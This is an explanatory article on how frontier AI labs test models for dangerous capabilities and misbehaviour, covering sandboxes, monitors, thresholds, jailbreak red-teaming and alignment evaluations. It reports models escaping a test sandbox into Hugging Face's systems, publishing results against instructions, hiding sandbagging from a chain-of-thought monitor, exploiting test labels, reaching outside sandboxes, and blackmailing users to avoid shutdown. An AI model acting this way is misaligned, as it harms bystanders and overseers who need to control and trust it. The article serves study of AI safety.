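# Safety testing before release and safety checks during training at frontier AI labs

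## How a frontier model is made and where harm can arise

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability any developer has reached. The companies that build such models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, check them for danger during training, before their own staff start using them, before public release, and for as long as they remain in use. The best-known check is pre-deployment testing, which a company does before it releases a model to outside users. By then the model has already run code, used tools and often worked alongside the company's staff, and it can do damage while doing any of these. Most of what outsiders know about the checks comes from the companies' own posts and policies, and outsiders can verify only part of it.

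The two main kinds of test are capability evaluations and alignment evaluations. A capability evaluation measures what a model can do, such as whether it could carry out a cyberattack if asked. An alignment evaluation measures what a model tends to do, such as whether it deceives its user or goes beyond its instructions without being asked to. Alignment is the fit between a model's behaviour and what its developers and users want. A model can raise concern on one kind of test and not the other. For example, a model that is able to write an attack may reliably decline to do so, and a model too weak to do much harm may still lie about having finished its work.

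Any test only samples a model's behavior, under conditions that the company sets up. A monitor is an automated system that reads the model's real activity, as it happens or shortly after, and flags whatever looks unsafe. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, suspicious activity at OpenAI moves up through several layers of automated review, and the system alerts a person if the evidence seems to call for intervention.

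A safeguard is anything that makes harm less likely or less severe. Examples include training a model to refuse certain requests, filtering its answers, restricting who can log in, and running a monitor that can trigger a stop. OpenAI groups its safeguards by function, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Monitoring detects trouble, alignment makes harmful actions less likely, and security measures limit what the system can access if both fail.

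### From plan to release

Work on a model and, at least in principle, on its safety starts with a plan. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) lists what established safety standards require at this stage: the system's purpose, boundaries, likely users and safety goals, and the criteria for acceptable risk. In an older industry, a safety goal can be as simple as "no single failure shall cause loss of life". This procedure fits frontier models badly because they have no single intended use, and what they can do depends on how people prompt them and which tools they connect. Planners therefore have to consider misuse as well as use, but Ziosi and colleagues find that most organisations do not list misuse scenarios systematically. No model exists yet, so the check at this stage is entirely on paper. It still matters because a limit is harder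 to loosen later if the company wrote it down before seeing any results.

Next comes pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text and other data. The model makes a guess, and software compares it with the real data and slightly adjusts the model's weights, the very large set of numbers that make up the model. The model has no tools or users at this point, so it can do little harm itself. The greater worry is that somebody steals the weights, because the thief could then run the model without the company's restrictions. Engineers also save checkpoints, which are copies of the model at one moment of its training, and a company can run capability evaluations on these long before the model is finished. These evaluations are an imperfect guide to the finished model, because later training changes what a model does with what it has learned.

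In reinforcement learning (RL), the model begins to act. It attempts tasks, and the training process adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. Each task, together with its tools and scoring rule, forms a training environment. For example, a model learning to repair a program must be able to run it, and one learning to find weaknesses in computer systems needs a system to attack. At this stage, only researchers and automated software run the model, often in many copies.

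The main protection at this stage is the sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to limit what a model can reach. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes how the company protects its research systems with sandboxes that restrict the model's privileges, virtual machines that separate the work from the underlying computer, and network barriers that cut the whole cluster off from the internet. The company now holds that frontier training should have no live internet access. It also has teams of its strongest models try to break out, which is a sensible test, though only as good as the models attempting it. OpenAI says it has to depend more on containment and monitoring because it cannot yet fully rely on a model's alignment during research.

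OpenAI counts testing as part of the same research stage. A test of a dangerous ability has to give the model the means to cause harm. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* notes that evaluations also often involve "helpful-only" variants, which lack the guardrails of the released version. Researchers have a good reason to use these variants, since testing a model that refuses every question reveals little about its abilities. But this makes testing one of the riskier periods in a model's lifecycle.

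The next stage is internal deployment, in which the developer's own staff and systems use the model for practical work, whether or not a public release follows. The model can access much more at this stage. Employees can connect it to the wider internet and the company's Slack messages, code repositories and internal infrastructure, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese-language summary of the November post. OpenAI says it now monitors every internal deployment that uses tools. The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also covers a review before internal deployment and the monitoring of internal use. It treats sandboxing in training separately from the sandboxing and blocking filters that apply once staff are using a model.

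The practice is less settled than those documents might suggest. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, asked developers whether outside safety tests came before or after broad internal deployment. Two of the answers indicated that staff got broad access to a model before outside testing was finished. One was "after", and the other was "partial", with only the outside tests for cyberattack skills, scheming and the model's awareness of its own situation complete by then.

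At public release, people and organisations outside the lab get access to the model. It can then reach whatever they connect it to, which for a coding agent such as OpenAI's Codex may include the files on a user's computer. Pre-deployment testing comes just before release, and refusals, filters, access limits and monitoring apply after it. Checking can also continue after release. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists post-release monitoring and investigations of serious incidents among the sources for the company's risk assessments.

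At each of these transitions, the company has to decide whether the model may move to the next stage. OpenAI requires a safety review before a model advances, and it has begun to ask for safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a given activity with a given model is safe enough. A company can also move a model back to an earlier stage. In 2026, OpenAI withdrew one model from internal use, changed its training and safeguards, and then gave a limited group of staff access again.

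### Three places where harm can arise

The stages reduce to three settings in which a model can hurt somebody: training and testing, internal use, and use after release.

The clearest example of harm during testing came in July 2026, when OpenAI models broke out of a cybersecurity test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face was neither a customer nor a participant in the test. In the Transformer article, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher who co-founded a nonprofit that writes standards for controlling AI, compared this sort of event to a new aircraft crashing on a test flight and hitting people on the ground. The comparison is imperfect because aircraft makers can choose to test over the sea, away from bystanders.

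The cases that companies have disclosed from internal use have been milder so far. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that was told to share some results only on Slack but also published them on a public website. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other people had already seen the method and used it in their own work. OpenAI presents this as a lesson from internal use, but the task was a benchmark, so the stages of testing and internal use can overlap.

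An employee with privileged access, or an outsider who breaks in, could also use an unrestricted model for an attack. Transformer raises a slower danger. Models now write much of the code that companies use to build later models (over 80% at Anthropic, by its own count), and a model could undermine that work by hiding inconvenient results or steering researchers towards dead ends, though this remains a hypothesis.

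After release, the standard worry is that someone outside the company will misuse the model. For example, a person with basic scientific training might ask for help with a known biological weapon and get the piece of guidance they lacked. Companies have built much of their policy around this hypothetical case.

### The frameworks, and why they began with the release date

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy linking test results to safeguards and decisions. It centers on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the developer has said it will require stronger safeguards. The developer tests whether a model is close to a threshold and adds safeguards if it is. Many of the policies call for a halt if those safeguards fall short. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and first proposed such policies, traces the earliest to September 2023.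 METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with such policies by December 2025.

Three frameworks matter most here. OpenAI tracks biological and chemical, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement capabilities under its Preparedness Framework, summarised in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). Models that reach its High threshold need safeguards before deployment, and those that reach its Critical threshold also need them during development. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework now in version 3.4, combines a roadmap of safety goals with published Risk Reports and outside review. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses Critical Capability Levels, the minimum abilities at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm without countermeasures.

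These policies change often. OpenAI said in August 2026 it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, much of which dates from 2023, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

The early emphasis was on release, and METR's count still shows it. All twelve policies include safeguards for deployment, while eight include conditions for halting development. That number may now be lower, because METR counted an older version of Anthropic's policy. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* reports that Anthropic has since said it would not stop developing a dangerous model if a competitor had already released a comparable one.

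This emphasis made sense for the models of the time, which mostly answered questions and had few tools. A dangerous answer could cause harm only if a person read it and acted on it, and before release only the company's own staff and testers could do so. Release sharply increased the number of people who could misuse the model, so just before release was about the right time to test.

Agents weaken that argument. An agent is a model that works through a task by itself, running code, reading the result and choosing its next step, sometimes for hours or days. It can cause harm without a person acting on its output, and it needs its tools during training, well before any release. Long tasks also make testing harder. OpenAI reported that its earlier models tended to stop and return to the user when they met a restriction, whereas the long-running model often kept looking for a way around it,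 and that the company's existing evaluations had not caught the resulting behaviour. Checking single actions can also miss the problem, because each step may look acceptable even when nobody would have approved the whole sequence.

OpenAI concluded that tests before release need to be combined with limited, closely monitored use. It was judging its own practice, and the conclusion suits a company that wants to keep deploying step by step. But the underlying point doesn't depend on OpenAI's word, because an hour-long test cannot directly show what a model does on its second day. Release still matters because it brings in by far the largest number of users, including malicious ones.

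The main checks fall across the stages as follows.

| Stage | What the model can reach | Main checks |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Nothing, as no model exists yet | Written scope, safety goals and limits on acceptable risk |
| Pretraining | No tools or outside systems | Security for the weights; evaluations of checkpoints |
| Reinforcement learning and testing | Tools inside a sandbox | Containment; monitoring; capability and alignment evaluations |
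| Internal deployment | Company code, messages and infrastructure; the wider internet | Review before staff get access; monitoring; access limits |
| Public release | Whatever users connect | Pre-deployment testing; refusals and filters; monitoring after release |

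## Testing for dangerous capabilities before release

Before a developer releases a frontier model, it tries to find out whether the model could help somebody cause a catastrophe, and whether the planned safeguards would prevent that. The work follows a fairly standard order. Staff describe a threat, decide how capable a model must be for the threat to become serious, build tasks that simulate the dangerous activity, and try to get the model's best possible performance on them. They then compare the scores with the threshold, choose safeguards, test those safeguards by attacking them, and publish the results. Much of this work produces numbers, but people must interpret them, and most of those people work for the company that wants to release the model.

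### Threats and thresholds

The first step, threat modelling, describes how a particular type of user could cause a particular harm with a model. Labs test only for the threats they have described. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only severe harm, meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The harm must also be plausible and measurable, must not have been possible with the tools available around 2021, and must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework in 2025 because it did not meet these criteria, and now handles it through usage rules and investigations of misuse.

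A useful threat model also identifies what currently stops people. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes the tests and safeguards for the company's current flagship model, gives a working hypothesis for biological weapons that novices mainly lack laboratory skill, especially the knowledge people gain by doing the work. OpenAI built its tests around that hypothesis, so if it is wrong, the tests measure the wrong thing.

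The table gives the abilities that define OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds and Anthropic's two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2.

| Threshold | What the model must be able to do |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, biological and chemical, High | Give a novice with basic relevant training meaningful help in creating a known threat |
| OpenAI, biological and chemical, Critical | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the production of a biological threat through connected equipment without human intervention |
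| OpenAI, cybersecurity, High | Remove bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the discovery and use of valuable flaws |
| OpenAI, cybersecurity, Critical | Find and exploit unknown flaws of all severity levels in many hardened critical systems without human intervention, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a high-level goal |
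| Anthropic, CB-1 | Significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to create, obtain and deploy known weapons |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | Substitute for world-leading specialists in developing new weapons from start to finish |

For weapons, the lower level covers novices and known threats, and the upper level covers experts and new ones. None of the definitions contains a number, so somebody has to decide how much help is "meaningful" and how many systems are "many". The wording can also change. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, CB-2 used to refer to helping moderately resourced teams backed by experts, until Anthropic rewrote it to refer to replacing world-leading expertise. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but the new version looks harder for a model to reach.

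### Tasks that stand in for the threat

Asking volunteers to try to build a real weapon would be too dangerous, so testers use proxies, which are safer tasks that need some of the same skills. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, an account of common practice by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes three approaches.

The easiest way to assess a new model for dangerous capabilities is to compare it with an earlier one that the developer has already assessed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 relies on this approach, starting from the finding that Opus 5 is no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5. The comparison saves a lot of work, but any mistake about the older model carries over to the new one.

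A bottleneck assessment tests whether a model has one specific skill that experts think attackers lack. For example, OpenAI gives its models 322 virology questions from SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks. Each question describes a laboratory problem and lists four to ten statements, and the model gets credit only if it picks every true statement and no false ones. Thirty-six virologists averaged 22.1%. OpenAI set its "indicative threshold", the score it treats as a warning sign, at 31%, roughly what an expert at the 80th percentile would get. GPT-6 Astra scored 55.78%.

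A threat simulation is closer to the real event. For example, two groups of novices might work through a long sequence of harmless laboratory steps, one group with the model and one without, while testers compare how often each group succeeds. This needs fewer assumptions about which skills matter, but it is slow and expensive. The Forum suggests moving on to these harder tests when the easier ones cannot rule out danger. OpenAI similarly runs automated tests on every model its framework covers and adds "deep dives", such as laboratory studies or expert attacks, when it wants more evidence.

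Proxies leave out much of what makes the real task hard, so a model can score high on one without being dangerous in the real world. For example, OpenAI tested GPT-5.5, which it released in April 2026, on 15 simulated network attacks, and the model succeeded at least once on 14 of them. When OpenAI set it to work on real, well-defended software for days at a time, it found promising flaws but never produced a complete working attack. Its main weakness was judging which leads deserved more effort. OpenAI therefore rated it High rather than Critical.

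The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, had similar reservations about its own results. GPT-5.5 completed the institute's 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network in one of ten attempts. The institute thought the same attack would take an expert 20 hours. But the simulations lacked active defenders and alarms, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The institute concluded only that the model might be able to attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once it had access.

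Scores can also be too high because the model has seen the answers. In one test, OpenAI gave Astra the description and fix for a known software flaw and asked it to build an attack. Astra failed, but then got in through a different old flaw that it remembered. In another test, testers did not tell the model how many of five candidate proteins were correct, but some versions of Astra worked it out from a label in the test software that contained the phrase "single_true".

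### Bringing out the model's full ability

A low score can mean that the model lacks the ability or that the testers failed to bring it out. Elicitation is the effort to rule out the second explanation, and a low score is reassuring only if that effort was thorough. OpenAI's policy is to approximate what a determined attacker could get from the model. Testers use the most powerful settings, a version that almost never refuses for safety reasons, and the best available scaffolding (software that gives a model tools and lets it work in steps). OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound on the model's ability, because people keep finding better ways to use a model after its release.

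Safety training can make a model appear less capable than it is, because the model may refuse questions it could answer. On a 60-question test of hands-on biological knowledge, Astra scored 63.33%, below the 80% threshold, but many of its failures were refusals or deliberately incomplete answers. When OpenAI counted all of those as correct, the score rose to 90%. That is a deliberate overestimate, but leaving those questions out would still give about 86%, above the threshold.

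Test scores also depend on how much time and computing power the model gets. The AI Security Institute let GPT-5.5 process up to 100 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) in each attempt at a simulated attack. Performance was still improving at that limit, so a larger budget might well have produced a higher score. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment posted on the forum LessWrong, raises the same concern about Anthropic's testing. The reviewers estimate that human participants in one RNA design task had two to ten times the resources of the model, which got one million tokens. They can't be certain that this held the model back, and they ask Anthropic to show how the score changes with a larger budget.

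A harder problem is a model that deliberately underperforms, which researchers call sandbagging. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a multiple-choice test about dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. OpenAI then told it to avoid detection as well. A monitor reading its chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before it answers, caught fewer than 11% of its deliberate wrong answers. The same monitor caught nearly all such answers from the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch Astra sandbagging covertly. The tests show that Astra can hide sandbagging when told to, but not whether it would sandbag unprompted. Even so, they make any low score from Astra weaker evidence that it lacks a dangerous capability, particularly as models can sometimes recognise that they are being tested.

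### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical threshold

Astra's cybersecurity assessment shows how these steps work together. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, after expert assessments and a few days of internal tests, it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level. After more testing, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) on 1 September that the model met the threshold, making it the first model OpenAI had rated Critical.

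The automated tests came first. ExploitBench contains 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model receives the flawed code and its fix, and has to build an attack. Astra scored 100%, even on its lowest reasoning setting. The scoring is generous, because one success in five attempts earns full marks for a flaw. OpenAI also suspected that Astra had seen some of the flaws in training, so it built a second version from 20 serious flaws that became public after the model's training data ended. Astra still did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two previously unreported flaws.

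That ruled out memory as the whole explanation, but both tests still included directions on where to look. OpenAI's experts therefore gave Astra a widely used browser and the core of an operating system, both hardened against attack, and told it to break in. It had the source code, ordinary research tools and up to 64 copies of itself. The experts supervised for safety but could not offer ideas or steer the work. Astra broke into the browser after 29 hours, but the experts then realised that this build lacked some of the protections in the public version. They asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. Astra gained full control of the operating system within 12 hours.

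OpenAI also brought in Irregular, a security company that tests AI models. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Its successes included attacks on browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

The measurements left it unclear whether the threshold had been met. It requires success against "many hardened real-world critical systems". OpenAI had detailed demonstrations on two, both by its own staff, and its outside tester had found a limit. "Fully hardened" may be a stricter standard than OpenAI's, which would explain part of the difference. Given this uncertainty, OpenAI chose the more cautious reading.

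Under OpenAI's framework, staff compile the results into a Capabilities Report. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of the company's own leaders, decides whether the model has crossed a threshold or needs more testing, and advises on safeguards. Senior management can accept or reject its recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the process. Outside testers provide evidence but don't have a vote.

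A company's danger rating for its own model is more believable when it is high, because a high rating brings delays and restrictions. But a frightening rating can also be good advertising, so it doesn't prove good faith. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, making roughly that complaint about Anthropic's handling of its Mythos model in April.

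### Choosing safeguards and attacking them

Once a model crosses a threshold, OpenAI lists the ways harm could happen, matches each to one or more safeguards, and decides how to measure whether each safeguard works. For Astra, it considered harm caused by a malicious user and harm caused by the model taking unauthorised actions. Its cybersecurity scenarios included a self-spreading attack on widely used software, disruption of industrial control systems, and a breach of the international financial system.

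To guard against malicious users, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful requests and added automated filters. One kind of filter monitors activity inside the model and pauses an answer that seems to be turning harmful while another system checks it. OpenAI applies stricter rules to accounts that look risky. Vetted security professionals can apply for looser rules through its Daybreak programme, because defenders often need the same techniques as attackers.

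To test all this, red-teamers (people or programs that play the attacker) look for jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to do what it should refuse. OpenAI ran a fixed set of cybersecurity jailbreaks against Astra without its filters, and the model refused 91.5% of them, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A rival program that OpenAI had kept out of training wrote half of those attacks, so memorisation alone doesn't explain the improvement. OpenAI then used an automated search to attack the model and filters together. One part of the search used about 200,000 GPU-hours, excluding the computing power used by the attacking models. The search found new jailbreaks, which OpenAI says it addressed.

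Four private firms also looked for jailbreaks and found none that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. To meet them, a jailbreak has to get the model to answer prohibited requests. Testers then check how much of the model's ability remains, since some jailbreaks get past the refusals but leave its answers too muddled to be useful. OpenAI accepts that universal jailbreaks, which work across many prohibited requests, probably exist for any model of this kind, and it aims to make them expensive to find. The firms' result therefore shows only that they failed within the time and budget they had, and a better-funded attacker might succeed.

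In biological testing, SecureBio found that the protected version of Astra refused 82.9% of the requests it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one in six still got some kind of answer, though SecureBio had noted that such answers from GPT-5.6 Sol varied widely in risk.

### The tested model and the released model

Outside testers often receive a checkpoint from late in training because the final version isn't finished. For GPT-5.5, the AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, each got what OpenAI called a "representative launch checkpoint" and another version that refused requests less often.

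Testing a slightly different version from the one released is usually good enough for measuring ability. A little more training is unlikely to turn a model that is bad at hacking into one that is expert at it, and a version with fewer refusals is better for this than the public one. Settings can still affect the results. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) says the company generally treats results for GPT-5.5 as strong evidence about GPT-5.5 Pro, which is the same model with extra computing power for each answer, and tests Pro separately where it thinks that power could change the risk.

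A late checkpoint is a much weaker guide to safeguards, because most of the protection lies in the filters, account rules and settings around the model. Astra completed 2.4% of requests to build proof-of-concept attacks under its standard rules, and 92% for users with Daybreak access. Anthropic sells one model under two names, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two, Fable is for general use and has extra safeguards for areas such as biology and cybersecurity. One wrong setting can undo a safeguard that worked perfectly in testing, so the only way to be sure a safeguard works is to attack the configuration that the public will use.

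In April 2026, the AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.5's safeguards, and its experts found a universal jailbreak in six hours. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the jailbreak worked on every malicious cybersecurity request that OpenAI had supplied, including tasks in which the model acted over several steps. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from verifying whether the final version worked.

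OpenAI said that it had fixed the weakness, and that its own external red-teaming had confirmed that the final configuration blocked every verified high-severity cybersecurity jailbreak. This may well be true, but it covers only jailbreaks that people had already found. The institute had found its own in six hours, so the public needed to know whether testers could find a new one in another few hours. No independent party had established this when the model went on sale.

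Shakeel Hashim, writing in Transformer, argued that the public had only OpenAI's word that the repaired safeguards worked. He acknowledged that they might be sound and that OpenAI could still watch for suspicious requests and ban accounts, but he objected to a company "grading its own homework" on a question of national security. The criticism is fair, even though OpenAI did more than it had to by giving the institute access. An outside check that ends before the final version can't confirm that the problems it found were fixed.

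### When the tests run out

A test saturates when models score so high on it that it no longer distinguishes strong models from stronger ones. Tests are now saturating quickly. OpenAI has retired the cybersecurity tests it used for the High level and is considering retiring two of its four High-level biology tests. Astra passed the thresholds on three of those biology tests and missed the fourth, and OpenAI treated it as High as a precaution. Saturation does little to weaken that conclusion, because the model has already shown the ability and OpenAI has applied the safeguards.

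Testing is harder at the next threshold, Critical, where OpenAI needs evidence that the model falls short. The company replaced two of its three Critical-level biology tests and now uses four, three of them new and based on unpublished laboratory data. Astra stayed below the warning level on all of them. For example, it scored 0.40 on predicting how changes to a human protein affect its function, below the warning level of 0.60.

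The result is less clear than it looks, because OpenAI admits that setting thresholds for the new tests was difficult. It calls the thresholds preliminary and based them partly on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. For safety reasons, none of the four tasks involves designing a dangerous pathogen. The score is measured, but experts had to guess both where to set the threshold and how closely the tasks relate to making a weapon.

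Anthropic relies on experts more directly. In *Section 2*, a summary of the company's evaluations of Claude Mythos Preview, hugobowne notes that the model saturated many of the concrete tests, so Anthropic's conclusion that catastrophic risk remained low involved judgement calls. Since February 2026, Anthropic's policy has also put less weight on whether a model crosses a threshold and more on an overall assessment of risk.

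Anthropic already treats Claude Mythos 5.1 as able to give the kind of help described in CB-1, but concluded that it had not reached CB-2. The reviewers on LessWrong agree with that conclusion but think the evidence for it is thin. Most of the evidence comes from experts who worked with the model and found its strategic judgement and ideas lacking. There may have been fewer than ten of these experts, and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. Anthropic had also disclosed no outside assessment of the chemical and biological risk, although it had given outsiders a near-final version of the model to assess other risks.

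An experienced virologist may notice that a plan would fail in the laboratory, which a multiple-choice test can't show, so expert judgement isn't necessarily worse than an automated score. But three people can easily miss the same problem, and outsiders can't reproduce their judgements. Expert assessment also takes time, and the reviewers doubt that it can keep up with faster releases.

OpenAI has faced the same criticism. The blogger TheZvi, in *GPT 5.5*, called that model's tests "pretty thin" and was not confident they would catch a new dangerous ability. He accepted the release anyway, largely because general reactions to the model suggested it was far from dangerous levels of capability. He wanted every lab to run every other lab's tests, which would at least make results comparable.

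The companies give a partial reply in their published policies. OpenAI says that it never meant the scores to decide the matter alone, and that it considers all the available evidence, including how reliable each test is. When the evidence is mixed, it tends to choose the higher rating, as it did with Astra. It also withholds some details because they could help attackers, but shows part of that material to selected outsiders. Anthropic has moved towards overall risk assessments for a similar reason, which is that no single score is enough to support the conclusion.

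This is a reasonable defence of a cautious rating but a weaker defence of a reassuring one, because "all the available evidence" then includes material that outsiders can't see, weighed by people whose employer wants to release the model. The reviewers of Mythos 5.1 suggest giving an independent assessor all the non-public data behind the decision, answering that assessor's questions, and letting it publish its own conclusion. OpenAI did part of this with Astra, when SecureBio tested versions with and without safeguards. SecureBio found record scores on two virology tests and gains on practical biology tasks, but OpenAI itself still decided that Astra remained below Critical.

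## Testing for misbehaviour before release

GPT-6 Astra's ability to break into a hardened browser is much more worrying if the model might do something similar on its own during an ordinary task. Alignment evaluations look for such tendencies. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations*, a set of recommendations from 13 November 2026, reduces the question to whether the model did the right thing with a given input.

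Developers mainly use four methods. They set up situations that tempt the model to misbehave, have another model hold long conversations with it, replay conversations from real users, and examine the model's internal activity while it works.

### Situations that tempt a model

In a constructed scenario, testers give the model a task, some tools and an opportunity to misbehave. They decide beforehand what counts as a failure, then run the scenario many times. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes fixed sets of these scenarios, which the company runs on successive models to see whether known problems have come back. The scenarios test, for example, whether an agent gets around an explicit denial, hides an obstacle from its user, or carries out an unauthorised request from another agent.

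Anthropic's Siren test, published in November 2026, checks whether a model can be tempted to look or reach outside its sandbox. The model gets a routine task in a deliberately weakened sandbox, and something useful, such as a file of passwords, is placed just outside. A second sandbox surrounds the first, so an escape does no damage. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Tests Whether AI Agents Can Be Tempted To Go Rogue* (2026), recent Claude models looked or reached outside the sandbox in 21–32% of more than 1,700 scenarios, though they rarely misused what they found. When the instructions described the sandbox and its rules, the rate fell to about 2% or less.

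The comparison suggests that most of the breaches happened when nobody had told the model where the boundary was. Developers can fix that easily, but 2% is still a lot for an agent that runs thousands of tasks a day, and nobody can write down every rule in advance. ETV Bharat also lists rates of 25.8% for Claude Mythos 5, 12.7% for Mythos 5.1 and 0.6–1.6% for the newest models. These can't describe the same conditions as the 21–32%, and the lowest would fit the runs with stated rules. Anthropic's researchers credit extra training for much of the improvement. If the training examples resembled the test, the improvement may not carry over to different situations.

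Other scenarios imitate jobs in which misbehaviour would be especially harmful. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four models, acting as research assistants inside an AI lab, would sabotage safety research. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) followed up earlier experiments in which models blackmailed a user to avoid being shut down. Its new cases include models sabotaging code and assisting fraud.

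One confirmed case is enough to show that a model will misbehave in a particular way under some conditions. It doesn't show how often the model would do so in normal use, because the testers chose conditions likely to provoke it. A test that finds no misbehaviour shows even less. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue similarly in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that tests can establish a minimum for a model's abilities but not a maximum. Fixed scenarios also cover only the failures that testers thought to look for. For example, OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy, or excessive flattery, when it put out the 2025 update to GPT-4o that it soon had to withdraw.

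One remedy is to let someone else choose the tests. The blogger TheZvi has proposed that labs run each other's tests. There is a precedent from the summer of 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own alignment tests on the other's public models. Anthropic found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing than its own models to go along with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that Claude models often declined to answer factual questions when they were unsure, which avoided errors but made them less useful. The scores were a poor basis for ranking the two companies' models because each company knew its own far better than its rival's. The exchange was more useful for showing each company what its own tests had left out.

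It did not address the more basic problem that the models might have behaved differently because they were being tested. Much of the work since then has been about this problem.

### Longer conversations

Anthropic's November recommendations criticise safety tests that judge a model by its answer to a single prompt. People often get harmful information gradually, so a model that handles the first message well may fail by the fifth. Business Standard describes Anthropic's example of a user who is planning a romance scam but claims to be helping a recently widowed relative find a financially secure partner. Each question may look harmless, and only the whole conversation reveals the intention to target vulnerable people.

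Anthropic recommends using another model to play the user. The simulated user reacts to each answer, so the conversation can develop differently every time, and the tested model fails if it gives an inappropriate response at any point. This method is closer to real use than a fixed list of questions, but it makes scores harder to compare because a longer conversation gives the model more chances to fail. A model with a 1% chance of failing on each turn would fail about 18% of twenty-turn conversations.

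The other habit is counting refusals. A model that refuses every question about suicide would get an excellent refusal score while failing to help people who need it. In *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Ryan quotes Anthropic as saying that when a user is in crisis, "simply declining to engage is, itself, a failure". In biology and cybersecurity, Anthropic wants models to help with legitimate requests but withhold operational details that would make an attack easier. Anthropic therefore recommends measuring both how often a model helps with harmful requests and how often it refuses harmless ones.

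Refusal tests remain common. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), which launched a public safety index on 1 December, scores models on refusing harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. This prevents a model from scoring well by refusing everything, but such an index can still fail to distinguish a bare refusal from a helpful response.

Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic, automates whole audits. A model generates the scenarios and runs them over many turns, which lets a small team cover far more situations than it could write by hand. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios and several measures to make them more realistic. The method is good at finding strange behaviour that nobody planned to test for, but the simulated user may not act like a real one.

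With this many transcripts, another model usually has to do the grading too. According to Business Standard, Anthropic warns that these judges may miss harmful content, favour longer answers, or favour models from their own developer. A judge might also pass a dangerous answer because it includes a safety warning. Anthropic recommends checking the judges against human experts, which is sensible but brings back some of the human work that automation was meant to save.

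### How much a clean result proves

Suppose a model misbehaves with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean result, set that chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small p, the solution is close to −ln(0.05)/n, or about 3/n. This is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate.

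Even 10,000 clean trials are consistent with a failure rate as high as 3 in 10,000. Over an assumed billion uses, that rate would mean 300,000 failures, though the true number could be far lower, or even zero. As a rough guide, Anthropic suggests at least 1,000 distinct items for a simple single-turn test and at least 100 for a complex multi-turn one. If a model passed every item, the upper bounds on its failure rate would be 0.3% and 3% respectively. Samples of that size can reveal common problems but are nearly useless for ruling out rare ones. To show with the same confidence that a failure happens less than once in a billion uses, a developer would need about three billion clean trials.

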